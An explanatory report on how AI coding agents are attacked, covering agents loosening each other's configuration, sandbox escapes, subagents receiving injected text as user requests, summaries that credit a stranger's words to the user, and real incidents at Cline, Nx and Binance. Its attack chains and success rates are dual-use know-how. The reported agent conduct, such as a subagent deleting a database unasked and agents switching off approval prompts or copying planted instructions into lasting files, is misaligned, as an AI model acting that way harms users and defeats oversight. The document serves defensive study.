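Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it and released a fix in August. *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the flaw a CVSS score of 7.8 (high). It lists Visual Studio 2022 from version 17.14.0 as affected and 17.14.12 as the first safe version. Rehberger's demonstration used VS Code, a separate product, so developers who have both should update both.

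Rehberger wanted a person to approve an agent's file changes before they take effect. Rehberger also warned in the post that one agent could overwrite another's configuration, since developers often use several agents in one project.

### Two agents in one project

In September 2025, Rehberger followed up on that warning and named the problem cross-agent privilege escalation. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Willison, 2025) explains that by then "sensible agents" could no longer change their own settings, but that the problem returns when several agents, such as Copilot and Claude Code, run on the same system. One agent loosens the other's restrictions, and the second may then loosen the first's. Rehberger called this "very possible today" and not well mitigated.

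*Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, 2026) reports the same result from a March 2026 test of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent refused to weaken its own settings but was willing to weaken the other's. Two minor versions earlier, Codex had agreed to weaken its own. The paper doesn't give the number of trials, so the test shows that the protection had a gap but not how often an attacker could exploit it. Both products have changed since.

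A sandbox around one agent can work as designed and still fail to stop this attack, because no process has to leave the sandbox. Sandboxes often make the agent's own configuration read-only but leave the rest of the project writable, since a coding agent has to edit project files. The second agent's configuration is also in the project, so the first agent's sandbox leaves it writable too. When the second agent next starts, it loads that file and runs with its own permissions, perhaps without a sandbox.

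Kaplan compares this to a much older Windows trick. The PowerShell command shell runs a startup script with the shell's own rights. A program with few rights can edit the script and wait for the user to open the shell as an administrator. The delay also makes the attack harder to notice, because nothing harmful happens in the session in which the agent reads the planted text.

One remedy is to keep security settings outside the project, where neither agent can change them. NVIDIA advises blocking writes to any agent's configuration files, including those of agents other than the sandboxed one.

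Listing all those files is hard. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 harnesses and found that nine load skills from the same folder in the user's home directory. A skill is a short instruction file for a particular kind of task. Sharing the folder saves users from installing each skill several times, but it also lets one agent write a skill there that eight others may follow.

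Li and colleagues also found that 10 of the 12 harnesses could change their own configuration when running in a mode that skips approval prompts. Only Claude Code and Aider still asked the user for approval. The tested versions were from 2026, months after Willison's post, so the lockdown Willison described was far from universal.

### Editor features that act on an agent's files

A code editor may also trust an agent's file. The Hacker News (2025) describes IDEsaster, a six-month study by the security researcher Ari Marzouk of extensions and integrated development environments (IDEs, or editors with built-in programming tools) that include AI agents. Marzouk found more than 30 flaws, 24 of them with CVE numbers, in products including Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro.dev, GitHub Copilot, Zed.dev, Roo Code, JetBrains Junie and Cline. According to Marzouk, several of the attack chains worked on every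 AI editor tested.

In each chain, planted text influences the model, the agent acts without needing approval, and a normal editor feature then causes the harm. Editors have long read project files to decide which helper programs to start or what to fetch from the web. This was reasonable when developers wrote or reviewed those files. Marzouk says makers of AI editors left these features out of their threat models, treating them as "inherently safe because they've been there for years".

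The Hacker News lists three groups of flaws with the vendors' responses.

| What the editor did with the agent's file | Products with a CVE number | Other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Sent private data out by fetching an address in the file | Cursor (CVE-2025-49150), Roo Code (CVE-2025-53097), Junie (CVE-2025-58335) | Copilot and Kiro.dev: no CVE; Claude Code: security warning |
| Ran a program because of changed editor settings | Copilot (CVE-2025-53773), Cursor (CVE-2025-54130), Roo Code (CVE-2025-53536), Zed.dev (CVE-2025-55012) | Claude Code: security warning |
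| Ran a program because of changed workspace settings | Copilot (CVE-2025-64660), Cursor (CVE-2025-61590), Roo Code (CVE-2025-58372) | None listed |

Marzouk also describes Rehberger's Copilot flaw, under the same CVE number. Rehberger had the agent turn off its own approval prompts, whereas in Marzouk's version the editor runs the attacker's program and the agent needs no further permission. Protecting only the setting that controls the prompts would have stopped Rehberger's demonstration but not Marzouk's.

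A flaw can have a CVE number even if the vendor has not fixed it. Anthropic's warning leaves users to decide whether to trust a project, which is hard when they are using the agent to find out what the project contains.

Both ways of running a program depend on the agent writing files without approval, which the affected products allow by default inside the project folder. Requiring approval for every write would stop the attack, but users would face constant prompts. Requiring it only for files that other programs act on would be less disruptive, if vendors could list them all.

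Such a list is still needed when agents run in a sandbox. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven flaws in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or loaded. One of the flaws was that Cursor accepted files in Claude Code's format for hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments. An agent in Cursor's sandbox could write such a file, and the commands then ran outside the sandbox. Cursor fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-48124, in version 3.0.0.

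Cohen and colleagues report that vendors have fixed five of the seven flaws. The other two are in Antigravity, and The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch them. Google considers them difficult to exploit because the user must first trust a repository that contains planted instructions. That reasoning is weak for a coding agent, since developers often open unfamiliar repositories.

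### How a subagent's task loses its origin

Text can also gain authority inside a single harness. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes "instruction privilege escalation", an attack that relies on the way harnesses divide a model's context into different types of messages. System messages contain rules from the vendor or developer, user messages contain the user's requests, and tool messages contain whatever the agent's tools return. Vendors train models to follow instructions in system and user messages, but not in tool messages.

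These types help only if they show where the text came from. A main agent often delegates work to a subagent, which starts with a new conversation. Suppose the main agent reads a setup guide in a stranger's repository. The harness puts the guide in a tool message, so the model has reason to be careful with any instructions in it. The main agent then writes a task for a subagent and repeats a step from the guide. The harness inserts the task into the subagent's conversation as a user message, so the stranger's instruction has the same form as a request from the user. The subagent doesn't see the original conversation, which shows that the step came from a stranger's file.

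He and colleagues rank the levels of authority as tool < user < system-effective. The highest level covers system prompts, developer instructions and anything else that the harness places above ordinary user messages. P(c) is the level at which a piece of content c first reached the agent, and P_har(c) is the level that the harness gives it in a later context. Instruction privilege escalation occurs when P_har(c) > P(c), even if no harm results. It becomes privilege escalation in the ordinary sense only when an agent acts on the text.

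In tool-to-user escalation, text from a tool reaches an agent as a user message. This happens with delegated tasks, and with persistent goals and scheduled tasks, which the harness stores and later sends to the agent as if the user had just typed them. In tool-to-system escalation, the text becomes part of the standing instructions for a custom subagent. It lasts longer because the harness loads those instructions every time it starts that subagent.

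Ye and colleagues studied a different failure, in which a model mistakes a stranger's text for the user's because of how it is written. Here the harness applies the wrong label to the text, and the subagent reads that label correctly.

He et al. first show the effect with Codex running GPT-5.5. A file in a repository asked the agent to start a server with an obvious back door. The main agent inspected the server, recognised the danger and refused. When it instead passed the request to a subagent, the subagent started the server.

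The same relabelling can mislead an automatic permission reviewer, such as those in Claude Code's auto mode, Codex and Qwen Code. The reviewer checks the conversation for signs of what the user wanted. In the Codex test, the reviewer rated the server as high risk but allowed it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action". The user had approved nothing, and the main agent had written the message that the reviewer treated as approval.

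The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because the subagent also started with a much shorter conversation and didn't inspect the server first. Some of the difference may come from this missing background, which would make the subagent less careful even if the harness labelled its task correctly. In practice, the wrong label and the missing background occur together, since harnesses deliberately give subagents a fresh context.

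### Thirteen objectives on six harnesses

The main experiment covered six harnesses and 13 attack objectives. Four objectives concerned confidentiality (such as stealing a service's key), three integrity (such as redirecting code downloads), and four availability (such as deleting a database). The other two gave the attacker remote control of the computer. In each test, the user asked the agent to set up and start a simple to-do application from a repository the researchers controlled. The researchers left the harmful code readable so that no attack could succeed because the model couldn't see what the code did.

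For comparison, He and colleagues tried three known injection methods that leave the injected text at tool level. These mostly failed, and none succeeded when a permission reviewer was active. Tool-to-user escalation through a subagent achieved all 13 objectives on every harness, with and without a reviewer. The researchers allowed up to ten attempts per objective, so the success rate per attempt is more informative than the number of objectives achieved.

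The tests covered two versions of tool-to-system escalation, one with the harmful purpose visible in the subagent's standing instructions and one with the harmful code in a separate file. The table shows the number of objectives achieved or the success rate per attempt.

| Harness and model | Permission reviewer | Known methods, best of three | Tool-to-user, per attempt | Tool-to-system, purpose visible | Tool-to-system, code in separate file, per attempt |
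|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | No | 0 of 13 | 31.7% | 0 of 13 | 86.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | No | 0 of 13 | 100% | 7 of 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | No | 7 of 13 | 61.7% | 8 of 13 | 86.7% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | No | 1 of 13 | 61.7% | 11 of 13 | 65.0% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | No | 0 of 13 | 64.9% | 7 of 13 | 86.7% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | No | 1 of 13 | 72.5% | 13 of 13 | 86.7% |
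| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | Yes | 0 of 13 | 37.1% | 0 of 13 | 76.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | Yes | 0 of 13 | 100% | 1 of 13 | 72.2% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | Yes | 0 of 13 | 59.1% | 8 of 13 | 61.9% |

Once the harness had relabelled the text as a user message, the attack succeeded 97.3% of the time on average. Claude Code's rate was lower almost entirely because its main agent often did not pass the harmful task on. Without a reviewer, it did so in only 13 of about 41 attempts, but the subagent then carried out the task every time. In one case, the subagent deleted the database before warning the user and asking whether this was intended.

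Better resistance to prompt injection should therefore help the main agent refuse to delegate an injected task, and newer models than these may do much better at this. It does little for the subagent, which receives what looks like a request from the user. The Dispatch attack's instructions also looked like a user request, but that attacker needed an extension on claude.ai, while this one only needs the agent to read a file.

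Permission reviewers made no clear difference to tool-to-user escalation. Claude Code's rate was slightly higher with a reviewer than without one, probably by chance given so few attempts. Codex's reviewer did lower the success rate of tool-to-system escalation, from 100% to 72.2%. Unlike Claude Code's reviewer, it can open the files that an action involves, and it sometimes found the harmful code. A reviewer that examines what a command will do depends less on a correct record of who requested it.

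Claude Code also refused every time the harmful purpose was visible in the subagent's instructions, even though those instructions had system-level authority. The weakness in the other version was that the models tended not to open the separate file.

The last column of the table doesn't account for the first stage of the attack, in which the attacker must get the custom subagent installed. With a reviewer active, installation succeeded 46.2% of the time on Claude Code. If the two stages are independent, the whole attack would work about 35% of the time there, compared with 76.5% for the second stage alone.

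The comparison with known methods probably exaggerates the effect of relabelling, because He et al. adapted their approach for Claude Code after finding that it scrutinised direct requests, whereas the three known methods follow published designs. But the gap is large on all six harnesses, and the results for goals and scheduled tasks, which need no subagent, also suggest that relabelling has an effect. The attacks achieved every objective in all four combinations tested: scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and goals in Codex.

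Some harnesses already withhold relabelled text from the reviewer, so the reviewer cannot mistake it for the user's approval. In Claude Code, a scheduled task reaches the working agent but not the reviewer, and Codex treats goals similarly. The researchers ran these two combinations without a reviewer, so it is unknown whether withholding the text would stop the attack.

He and colleagues propose no defence, but their diagnosis suggests that a harness should record where text came from whenever it builds a new context. Designs that track labels on data develop this idea further. *DelegateGuard* (2026) instead proposes limiting authority, so that a subagent can never receive more permissions than its parent agent. This would not have protected the user in these tests if the main agent already had permission to run the harmful code.

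### Summaries that attribute a stranger's words to the user

Long conversations create the same problem without a second agent. When a conversation no longer fits in the model's context, the harness asks a model to summarise it, discards the original and continues from the summary. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) studied this step in nine coding harnesses.

Five of them (pi, OpenCode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands) first turn the whole conversation into one long text, with plain-text labels to show who said what. They do not stop a web page or file from imitating these labels, so the summariser can mistake its text for the user's. The summariser is meant to record the user's instructions, so it records the false one too. In Dabirsiaghi's tests, a false approval entered the summary as the user's own in 87% to 100% of cases.

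The other four (Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue) keep each message's type in a separate field that outside text cannot change, and the same attack never succeeded against them. The planted words often remained in the summary, but with a note that they came from a document.

Codex, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code preserve the origin of text when they summarise a conversation, but they lost it in every successful subagent attack that He and colleagues ran. A harness can handle one step correctly and fail at another, so testers have to check each place where it rebuilds the context.

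Agents acted on a false approval in the summary nearly every time after short test conversations, but only 20% to 40% of the time when the context was full, as it normally would be before a harness summarises. In a live test of pi, where the planted text came from a web page, the agent ran the attacker's program in about half of the sessions, and in none of the matching sessions without the false approval. Dabirsiaghi's other tests used the harnesses' real summarising components but a simple substitute for the agent, with no approval prompts or sandbox, so they measure only the model's decision.

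This flaw is easier to repair than most prompt injection problems because the harness still has the user's real messages in memory. Dabirsiaghi wrote a check that compares the summary with those messages and marks any unsupported claim as coming from an unknown source. It caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly marked 2% of legitimate content. Telling the summariser to ignore planted instructions stopped only 13% to 25%. The simplest repair is to alter any imitation labels in outside text before joining the messages, or to keep the message types separate as the other four harnesses do. Developers who build on one of the five affected harnesses inherit the flaw and may not have read the code that causes it.

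### From one session to later ones

Relabelled text is most dangerous when it also persists. Li and colleagues studied both effects with an automated tool that looks for every source a harness loads into its model's context. The tool confirmed 282 sources across the 12 harnesses. They include instruction files, skills and settings, as well as details of the working environment, such as folder listings, that few users would think of as instructions. The harnesses gave 183 of the sources (65%) system-level authority.

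Harnesses also differ in how much authority they give a project's instruction file. Codex and Claude Code treat it as the user's words, while Cline, Kimi CLI, OpenCode, OpenClaw, pi and Qwen Code give it system-level authority. An instruction that one agent writes into a shared file may therefore carry more authority with the next agent than it did with the first.

Li and colleagues tested whether an agent would copy a harmless instruction from a source with low authority or a short life into one with more authority or a longer life. They then deleted the original, restarted the agent and gave it an unrelated task. With GPT-5.5, the agent copied the instruction in 1,315 of 1,761 cases (75%), and the instruction changed the agent's behaviour in 1,034 (59%).

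These rates don't predict how often real attacks would succeed. Models have little reason to refuse a harmless instruction, which would make the rates too high, but the tool also used simple wording that a skilled attacker could improve. The test does show that removing the original planted text is not enough to clean up after an attack, because the agent may already have copied it elsewhere.

OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and the makers of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline released new versions to reduce the risk. Li and colleagues also want every vendor to publish a context manifest, a list of the sources its harness loads and the authority it gives each one. Administrators could use the manifest to see which files to protect and where to look for instructions an agent has left behind, but it would not block any attack.

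## Chains used in real attacks

Researchers built the chains described so far and mostly ran them on test machines. Attackers have also used AI agents, but in the three best-documented cases nobody took over a local agent from a web page. The closest case is the February 2026 attack on the makers of the coding agent Cline, which probably began with text on a public website and ended with unwanted software on developers' computers. In the attacks on the build tool Nx and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the intruders used AI tools only after gaining access by other means.

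### The unauthorised Cline release

Cline's source code is on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue, a public report of a bug or a request. On 21 December 2025, the maintainers added a bot that read each new issue and drafted a first response. The bot was Anthropic's Claude, running in an automated job on GitHub's servers. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explains that the job placed the issue's title directly in the model's prompt and allowed the model to run commands. A stranger could therefore use an issue's title to instruct the bot to install a program. Security researcher Adnan Khan tried this on a copy of the project, and Claude complied every time.

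The maintainers had limited the bot on GitHub to reading the code and writing on issues, and the only secret it held directly was a key for Anthropic's service. But it shared a cache, a store of files kept to save time, with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. Someone who controlled the bot could replace files in the cache, and the nightly job would then load and run them. That job held credentials for the three places where Cline publishes its software: the VS Code Marketplace, a similar catalogue called OpenVSX, and npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

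Cline's nightly credentials could also publish its production releases, because the two extension catalogues tie a credential to the publisher rather than to a single extension. npm can tie a credential to one package, but Cline used the same package for nightly and production releases.

Khan reported all this privately on 1 January 2026, wrote again three times without getting a substantive answer, and published on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the bot. It also stopped its publishing jobs from using the cache and began replacing credentials. The next day an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every old token and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases.

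According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), staff deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They checked npm's page for the organisation's tokens, which showed none active, but that page didn't list the exposed token.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change from the previous release was an added installation step that installed OpenClaw. The altered version was current for about eight hours, until Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. Cline then revoked the right token.

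The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, a figure repeated in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. According to a report collected in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, the package normally gets about 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. The attack therefore seems to have reached the people and automated systems that would have downloaded Cline that morning anyway. Nobody has published the number of computers affected, but Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations. Cline says its editor extensions, which had more than five million installations, were never affected.

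### Established and inferred links

Cline has confirmed the beginning and the end of this chain, but the middle rests on circumstantial evidence.

| Link | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's issue title could make the bot run a program | Khan's tests on a copy; Cline's confirmation | Established |
| Someone tried this on Cline's real project | An issue opened on 28 January, preserved in a public archive | Established |
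| The bot obeyed | Khan's tests; the timing of later events | Inferred |
| Someone altered the shared cache | Unusual failures in the nightly job from 31 January to 3 February | Inferred |
| An outsider obtained the npm token and published version 2.3.0 with it | Cline's advisory and post-mortem | Established |
| The outsider got the token by way of the bot | No other route is known | Inferred |
| One person did all of it | The order of events | Inferred |

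The security researcher Michael Bargury brought the issue of 28 January to light in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), after recovering it from an independent archive of GitHub's public activity. The issue's author had changed the title and closed the issue within about five minutes, and it later disappeared from GitHub. The title closely followed text that Khan had used on the test copy, which was public. Khan denies having tested anything on Cline's own project, and Bargury attributes the issue to a separate, unidentified account.

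This order of events matters for judging Khan's decision to publish. The release on 17 February came eight days after the disclosure. Cline had removed the bot by then, and the release needed only a token that was already exposed, although Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that an unknown actor exploited the same flaw. The attempt on the real project came 12 days before Khan's article and almost four weeks after Khan's first report. If Cline had responded promptly to that report, it would have removed the bot before anyone outside tried to exploit it.

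Bargury's earlier post, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise*, calls the issue the "confirmed" way in, and his later post says the credentials were lost the minute the issue appeared. Both claims go further than the evidence. The bot had no direct access to the publishing credentials, so an attacker who came through it had to wait for a nightly job to run. Khan noticed failures in those jobs that began three days after the issue appeared. They match a fault that Khan's published research tool for altering caches can leave behind, which makes tampering likely. Khan still calls the bot only "the most obvious path", and the public evidence supports little more than that.

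The motive is also unknown. Bargury thinks the intruder was a bug hunter making a point, because the added software was not malware and the same account had probed a New Relic test project the day before. That is plausible, but it would be an odd demonstration, since it installed a program on strangers' machines without asking them or Cline.

### OpenClaw on developers' machines

The incident did little harm. Cline describes the payload as "benign" and rates the incident low in severity in its advisory. OpenClaw is a legitimate project, and Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the installation neither set up nor started the gateway. Without the gateway, no agent was running to receive orders.

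Bargury objects to the low rating, writing "This is as high as it gets". The rating here depends heavily on whether it measures what the intruder did or what the intruder could have done. The same token would have let the intruder replace Cline's program with a malicious one that ran with each developer's permissions.

The attacker may have chosen OpenClaw as a joke, but an agent installed this way could be used to do serious harm. Snyk quotes the researcher Yuval Zacharia, who points out that an attacker who can send instructions to such an agent would not need to write any malware. The agent can already run commands and read files, and security software would recognize it as a well-known developer tool. There is no evidence that anyone tried this with the copies installed in February. People who installed version 2.3.0 still have to remove OpenClaw themselves, because it is a separate program,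 and Snyk also advises them to replace any credentials stored on the computer.

If the inferred links are right, the first half of the attack is a clear case of a confused deputy. The web-facing bot had permission to run commands, and a stranger without that permission used the bot to run them. But the bot ran on GitHub's servers, not on a user's computer. The attack reached developers' machines through an ordinary software update, in which npm ran the package's installation step with the rights of whoever installed it. Cline's own agent played no part in that step, and OpenClaw was just the software the attack installed. A project whose product wasn't an AI agent could have been attacked in the same way if it had used the same bot.

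Khan recommended preventing bots that sort issues from running commands or changing files, and not using a shared cache for jobs with publishing credentials. Either precaution would have broken the chain Khan described. Separate packages and credentials for test versions would have limited the damage to people who installed those versions.

Stricter publishing would also have helped. StepSecurity found that legitimate Cline releases carried a signed record linking them to the source code and the build system, but version 2.3.0 was published by hand without one. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* describes the stolen token as a way around the trusted process. Plate advises disabling old tokens when adopting the trusted process, since it does little good while those tokens still work. After the attack, Cline switched its npm publishing to short-lived credentials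 issued through GitHub.

The flaw in Cline's Kanban server that let web pages reach a local agent is a separate issue, with its own entry in GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package*.

### Malware that used the victims' own agents

Six months earlier, attackers had stolen the npm token of another project, Nx, through a GitHub job, without needing a language model. Nx is a tool for building large software projects, with over 3.5 million npm downloads a week according to The Hacker News (2025). In a record in the GCVE (2025) vulnerability database, Google's open-source security team attributes the theft to a GitHub job that allowed outsiders to inject code. According to the timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, the Nx team tried to undo the faulty job on 22 August 2025, but the job remained reachable, and the attacker extracted the token two days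 later.

On the evening of 26 August, the attacker published malicious versions of eight Nx packages over about two hours. npm removed them roughly four hours after the first appeared. Early the next morning, the Nx team discovered that its VS Code extension had been installing the malicious versions automatically, so some developers may have received them without choosing to update.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-10894* (2025) reports that the malware searched the computer for credentials and posted what it found on GitHub, in a repository under the victim's own account. Snyk adds that the malware also launched Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI or Amazon Q where a developer had installed them, and used them to find valuable files and send out data. It ran them in modes that skip approval prompts. Vendors provide these modes so that agents can work unattended, but a program running under the developer's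 account can also select them.

In the Dispatch attack, an extension with few rights gained those of a desktop agent. The Nx malware already had the user's rights when it called the agents, so they gave it no new access. But they could interpret a general request and search an unfamiliar computer, whereas an ordinary malicious program has to specify in advance which files it wants. It is unclear how much this helped the attackers. GitLab's summary attributes the scanning to the packages' own code and mentions no AI tool, and Snyk gives no figures for what the agents found.

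The Nx case involved a real attacker and real local agents but no web-facing agent, so it is best seen as evidence of what happens after a break-in. A sandbox or approval prompt that the calling program can switch off does not protect against malware on the same account. Anthropic had this situation in mind when it placed the ToolJack report outside its threat model.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance. The company's first notice, *Security Incident Update*, appeared the next day and pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop, but did not mention AI. A fuller report on 3 November said the attackers also used one of Binance's internal AI tools.

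The attackers used the AI tool late in the operation. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they infected an engineer's computer in September with a malicious coding test, given during a sham recruitment process. On 20 October they used that computer and the AI tool to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs Binance's transactions. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the attackers compromised two engineers' computers by deception and used a third for the theft itself, so the third was probably one of those they reached with the tool's help.

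Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers this the only new element. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other methods as a tampered package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," Segal says. Segal thinks security specialists have concentrated on what attackers can do with AI and neglected what they can do with their victims' AI. Segal also calls the Binance hack the first large incident to bring the neglected risk to public attention. The Nx malware had done so a year earlier on a smaller scale.

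Constantin and Segal describe what the tool helped the attackers achieve but not how it worked, so it is unclear whether the tool gave them new privileges. If it had permission to act on colleagues' computers and the infected engineer did not, the attackers used it as a confused deputy, and its permissions were the boundary that failed. If it only helped them write a script or find information, it saved them time but gave them no new authority. Binance has promised a technical account, which may show which of these happened.

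Either way, the theft belongs under lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from one compromised machine to the next, rather than escalation from a web-facing agent to a local one. The attackers got in by deceiving people, and the AI tool was already inside the company.

No coding agent let the attackers into Binance, though the title of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, could suggest otherwise. The article refers to an engineer who wanted an AI coding tool in June and clicked a malicious advertisement. The engineer downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets, which helped them choose their next target.

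### Why the public record may undercount attacks

The Cline attack became public because the intruder published a release, which StepSecurity's automated monitoring flagged at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after it appeared. If the intruder had kept the token and published nothing, the visible traces would have been some failed nightly jobs and an anonymous email. Cline had already examined its releases and told Khan that its users didn't need to do anything.

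The issue, the account that opened it and the files it pointed to are all gone from GitHub. Bargury couldn't recover the files, and could recover the issue only because the project was public and an outside archive had recorded its activity. No such archive exists for a company's private bug tracker or a developer's laptop. The laptop's own logs may not help either, as with the ClawJacked and Kanban flaws.

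Official lists also have gaps. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws includes only those with a CVE number. GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) lists the Cline release under a GitHub advisory number, with a title about an unauthorised publication, so someone searching by CVE number or for "prompt injection" could easily miss it. The bot's weakness was also in Cline's private configuration, so users had no product to patch. The Nx compromise has a CVE number, but that number covers the malicious packages, not the misuse of Claude Code or Gemini CLI.

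Victims may not know what happened or may prefer not to say. Binance's first notice did not mention the AI tool, which the company disclosed only later. Segal points out that fake job interviews make reporting harder, because an employee who suspects that a coding test was malicious has to admit to looking for another job in order to report it. Segal has no information that this delayed anything at Binance, but suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish such reports.

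Given these gaps, some attacks on agents have probably gone unreported, but the number is unknown and may be small. Chains that pass through a local agent often depend on a particular product, version and setting, and attackers still do very well without them. In the Binance theft, the attackers needed a recruiter's profile and a patient target before any AI tool was useful.

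## How far the comparison with lateral movement in networks holds

Network defenders have long worked to map and block lateral movement like that in the Binance theft. Since early 2026, several researchers and security companies have argued that AI agents give intruders another way to move between systems. If they are right, people who defend local agents can use many of the same methods.

### From one computer to the next

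An intruder in a company's network rarely starts on the machine that holds what they want. MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of intrusion techniques, defines lateral movement as entering and controlling remote systems on a network, often by way of several computers and accounts. The intruder needs a machine that will accept a connection and usually a credential that works on it. For example, they may find a password stored on an employee's laptop, use it to log in to a server, and look there for more passwords.

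ATT&CK also lists exploiting a flaw in a server's software, taking over a session that a user has already opened, and misusing the programs that administrators use to install software on many machines at once. MITRE notes that legitimate credentials and the system's own tools may be stealthier than software the intruder brings along.

Defenders plan for lateral movement with attack graphs. Each point in the graph is something an intruder could control, such as one employee's account on one laptop. An arrow runs from one point to another if controlling the first would let the intruder take the second. Any route along the arrows is a possible attack. Many routes often share an arrow, so deleting one administrator's password from an ordinary laptop may block dozens of attacks. Most arrows depend on yes-or-no facts that defenders can check in advance, such as whether a password works on a server.

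### The promptware kill chain

A kill chain is a list of the stages an attacker goes through, each of which gives defenders a chance to stop the attack. The most detailed one for AI systems comes from Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*. They use "promptware" for prompts that work like malware, and give it seven stages:

1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the model's context.
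2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do something it was trained or told to refuse, which is usually called jailbreaking.
3. Reconnaissance: the text has the model find out which tools and data it can use.
4. Persistence: the text survives in the agent's memory or in a document it will read again.
5. Command and control: the agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, applications, users or devices.
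7. Actions on objective: the attacker steals data, runs a program or does other harm.

Attackers can skip or combine stages. Brodt and colleagues applied the scheme to 36 published studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026.

| Period | Cases | Four or five stages | Lateral movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 8 |
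| Total | 36 | 22 | 11 |

The paper's abstract reports "at least twenty-one" cases with four or more stages, although its breakdown adds up to 22. No case went beyond five stages. Only two used command and control through prompts, and only one included reconnaissance.

The share of cases with lateral movement rose from a quarter in 2024 to 38% in the latest period, but two more such cases in 2024 would have erased the increase. The table is better evidence of what is possible than of what attackers do, because most of the cases are demonstrations by researchers, who have good reason to publish more elaborate attacks than those already published.

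Brodt and colleagues also define lateral movement broadly. In four of the 11 cases, it is an agent misusing permissions it already had. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, an essay for general readers by Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), uses one of these cases as an example. Text in a calendar invitation led Google Assistant to open Zoom and stream video of the user. The attack crossed from one application to another, but the attacker did not gain a second machine.

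Their other example is much closer to lateral movement in networks. An email assistant copied the planted text into the messages it drafted, and the text then reached the recipients' assistants.

### Agents as a third kind of pivot

A pivot is a system that intruders use to reach other systems. Orca Security argues that an organisation's AI tools can serve as pivots. It calls this AI-induced lateral movement and describes it as a third dimension of lateral movement, after networks and identities. In its main scenario, intruders control a minor program in a company's cloud account. They can't reach other machines or find useful passwords, but they can edit the labels on the company's servers. They write instructions in a label and wait for a security engineer's AI assistant to read it.

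Orca tried this on Prowler, an open-source program that checks cloud accounts for weaknesses. The labels made Prowler's assistant write like a pirate, list its tools and call a harmless one. Orca calls its second scenario, in which a customer's order contains hidden instructions, a hypothesis. Orca showed that text in an overlooked field can steer an assistant, but not that an intruder can use this to reach another system. Orca, which sells cloud security, predicted that the technique would dominate 2026. Of the two well-documented attacks that year, only the one on Cline resembles the technique, and only if the inferred steps are right.

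The security consultant Schneider (2026) develops the idea as "agent-mediated lateral movement" in *AI agents as attack pivots*. (Schneider is not the Schneier who co-wrote the kill chain.) An agent is connected to many systems, acts on them without a person approving each step, and receives instructions and data through the same channel. It can therefore form a "trust bridge" between a public comment field and a system that wasn't designed to accept instructions from the public.

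Although agents use credentials, Schneider distinguishes this attack from familiar credential abuse because the attacker never touches the credentials. An ordinary intruder steals a token and uses it elsewhere, whereas here the attacker manipulates the program that legitimately holds the token into using it.

### MITRE's graph of attacks on OpenClaw

In February 2026, MITRE drew an attack graph for OpenClaw using the terms of ATLAS, the counterpart of ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. The graph combines four investigations: control panels that users had left open to the internet, a malicious skill, the one-click link flaw, and HiddenLayer's web page with hidden instructions. Only the last two start from a web page.

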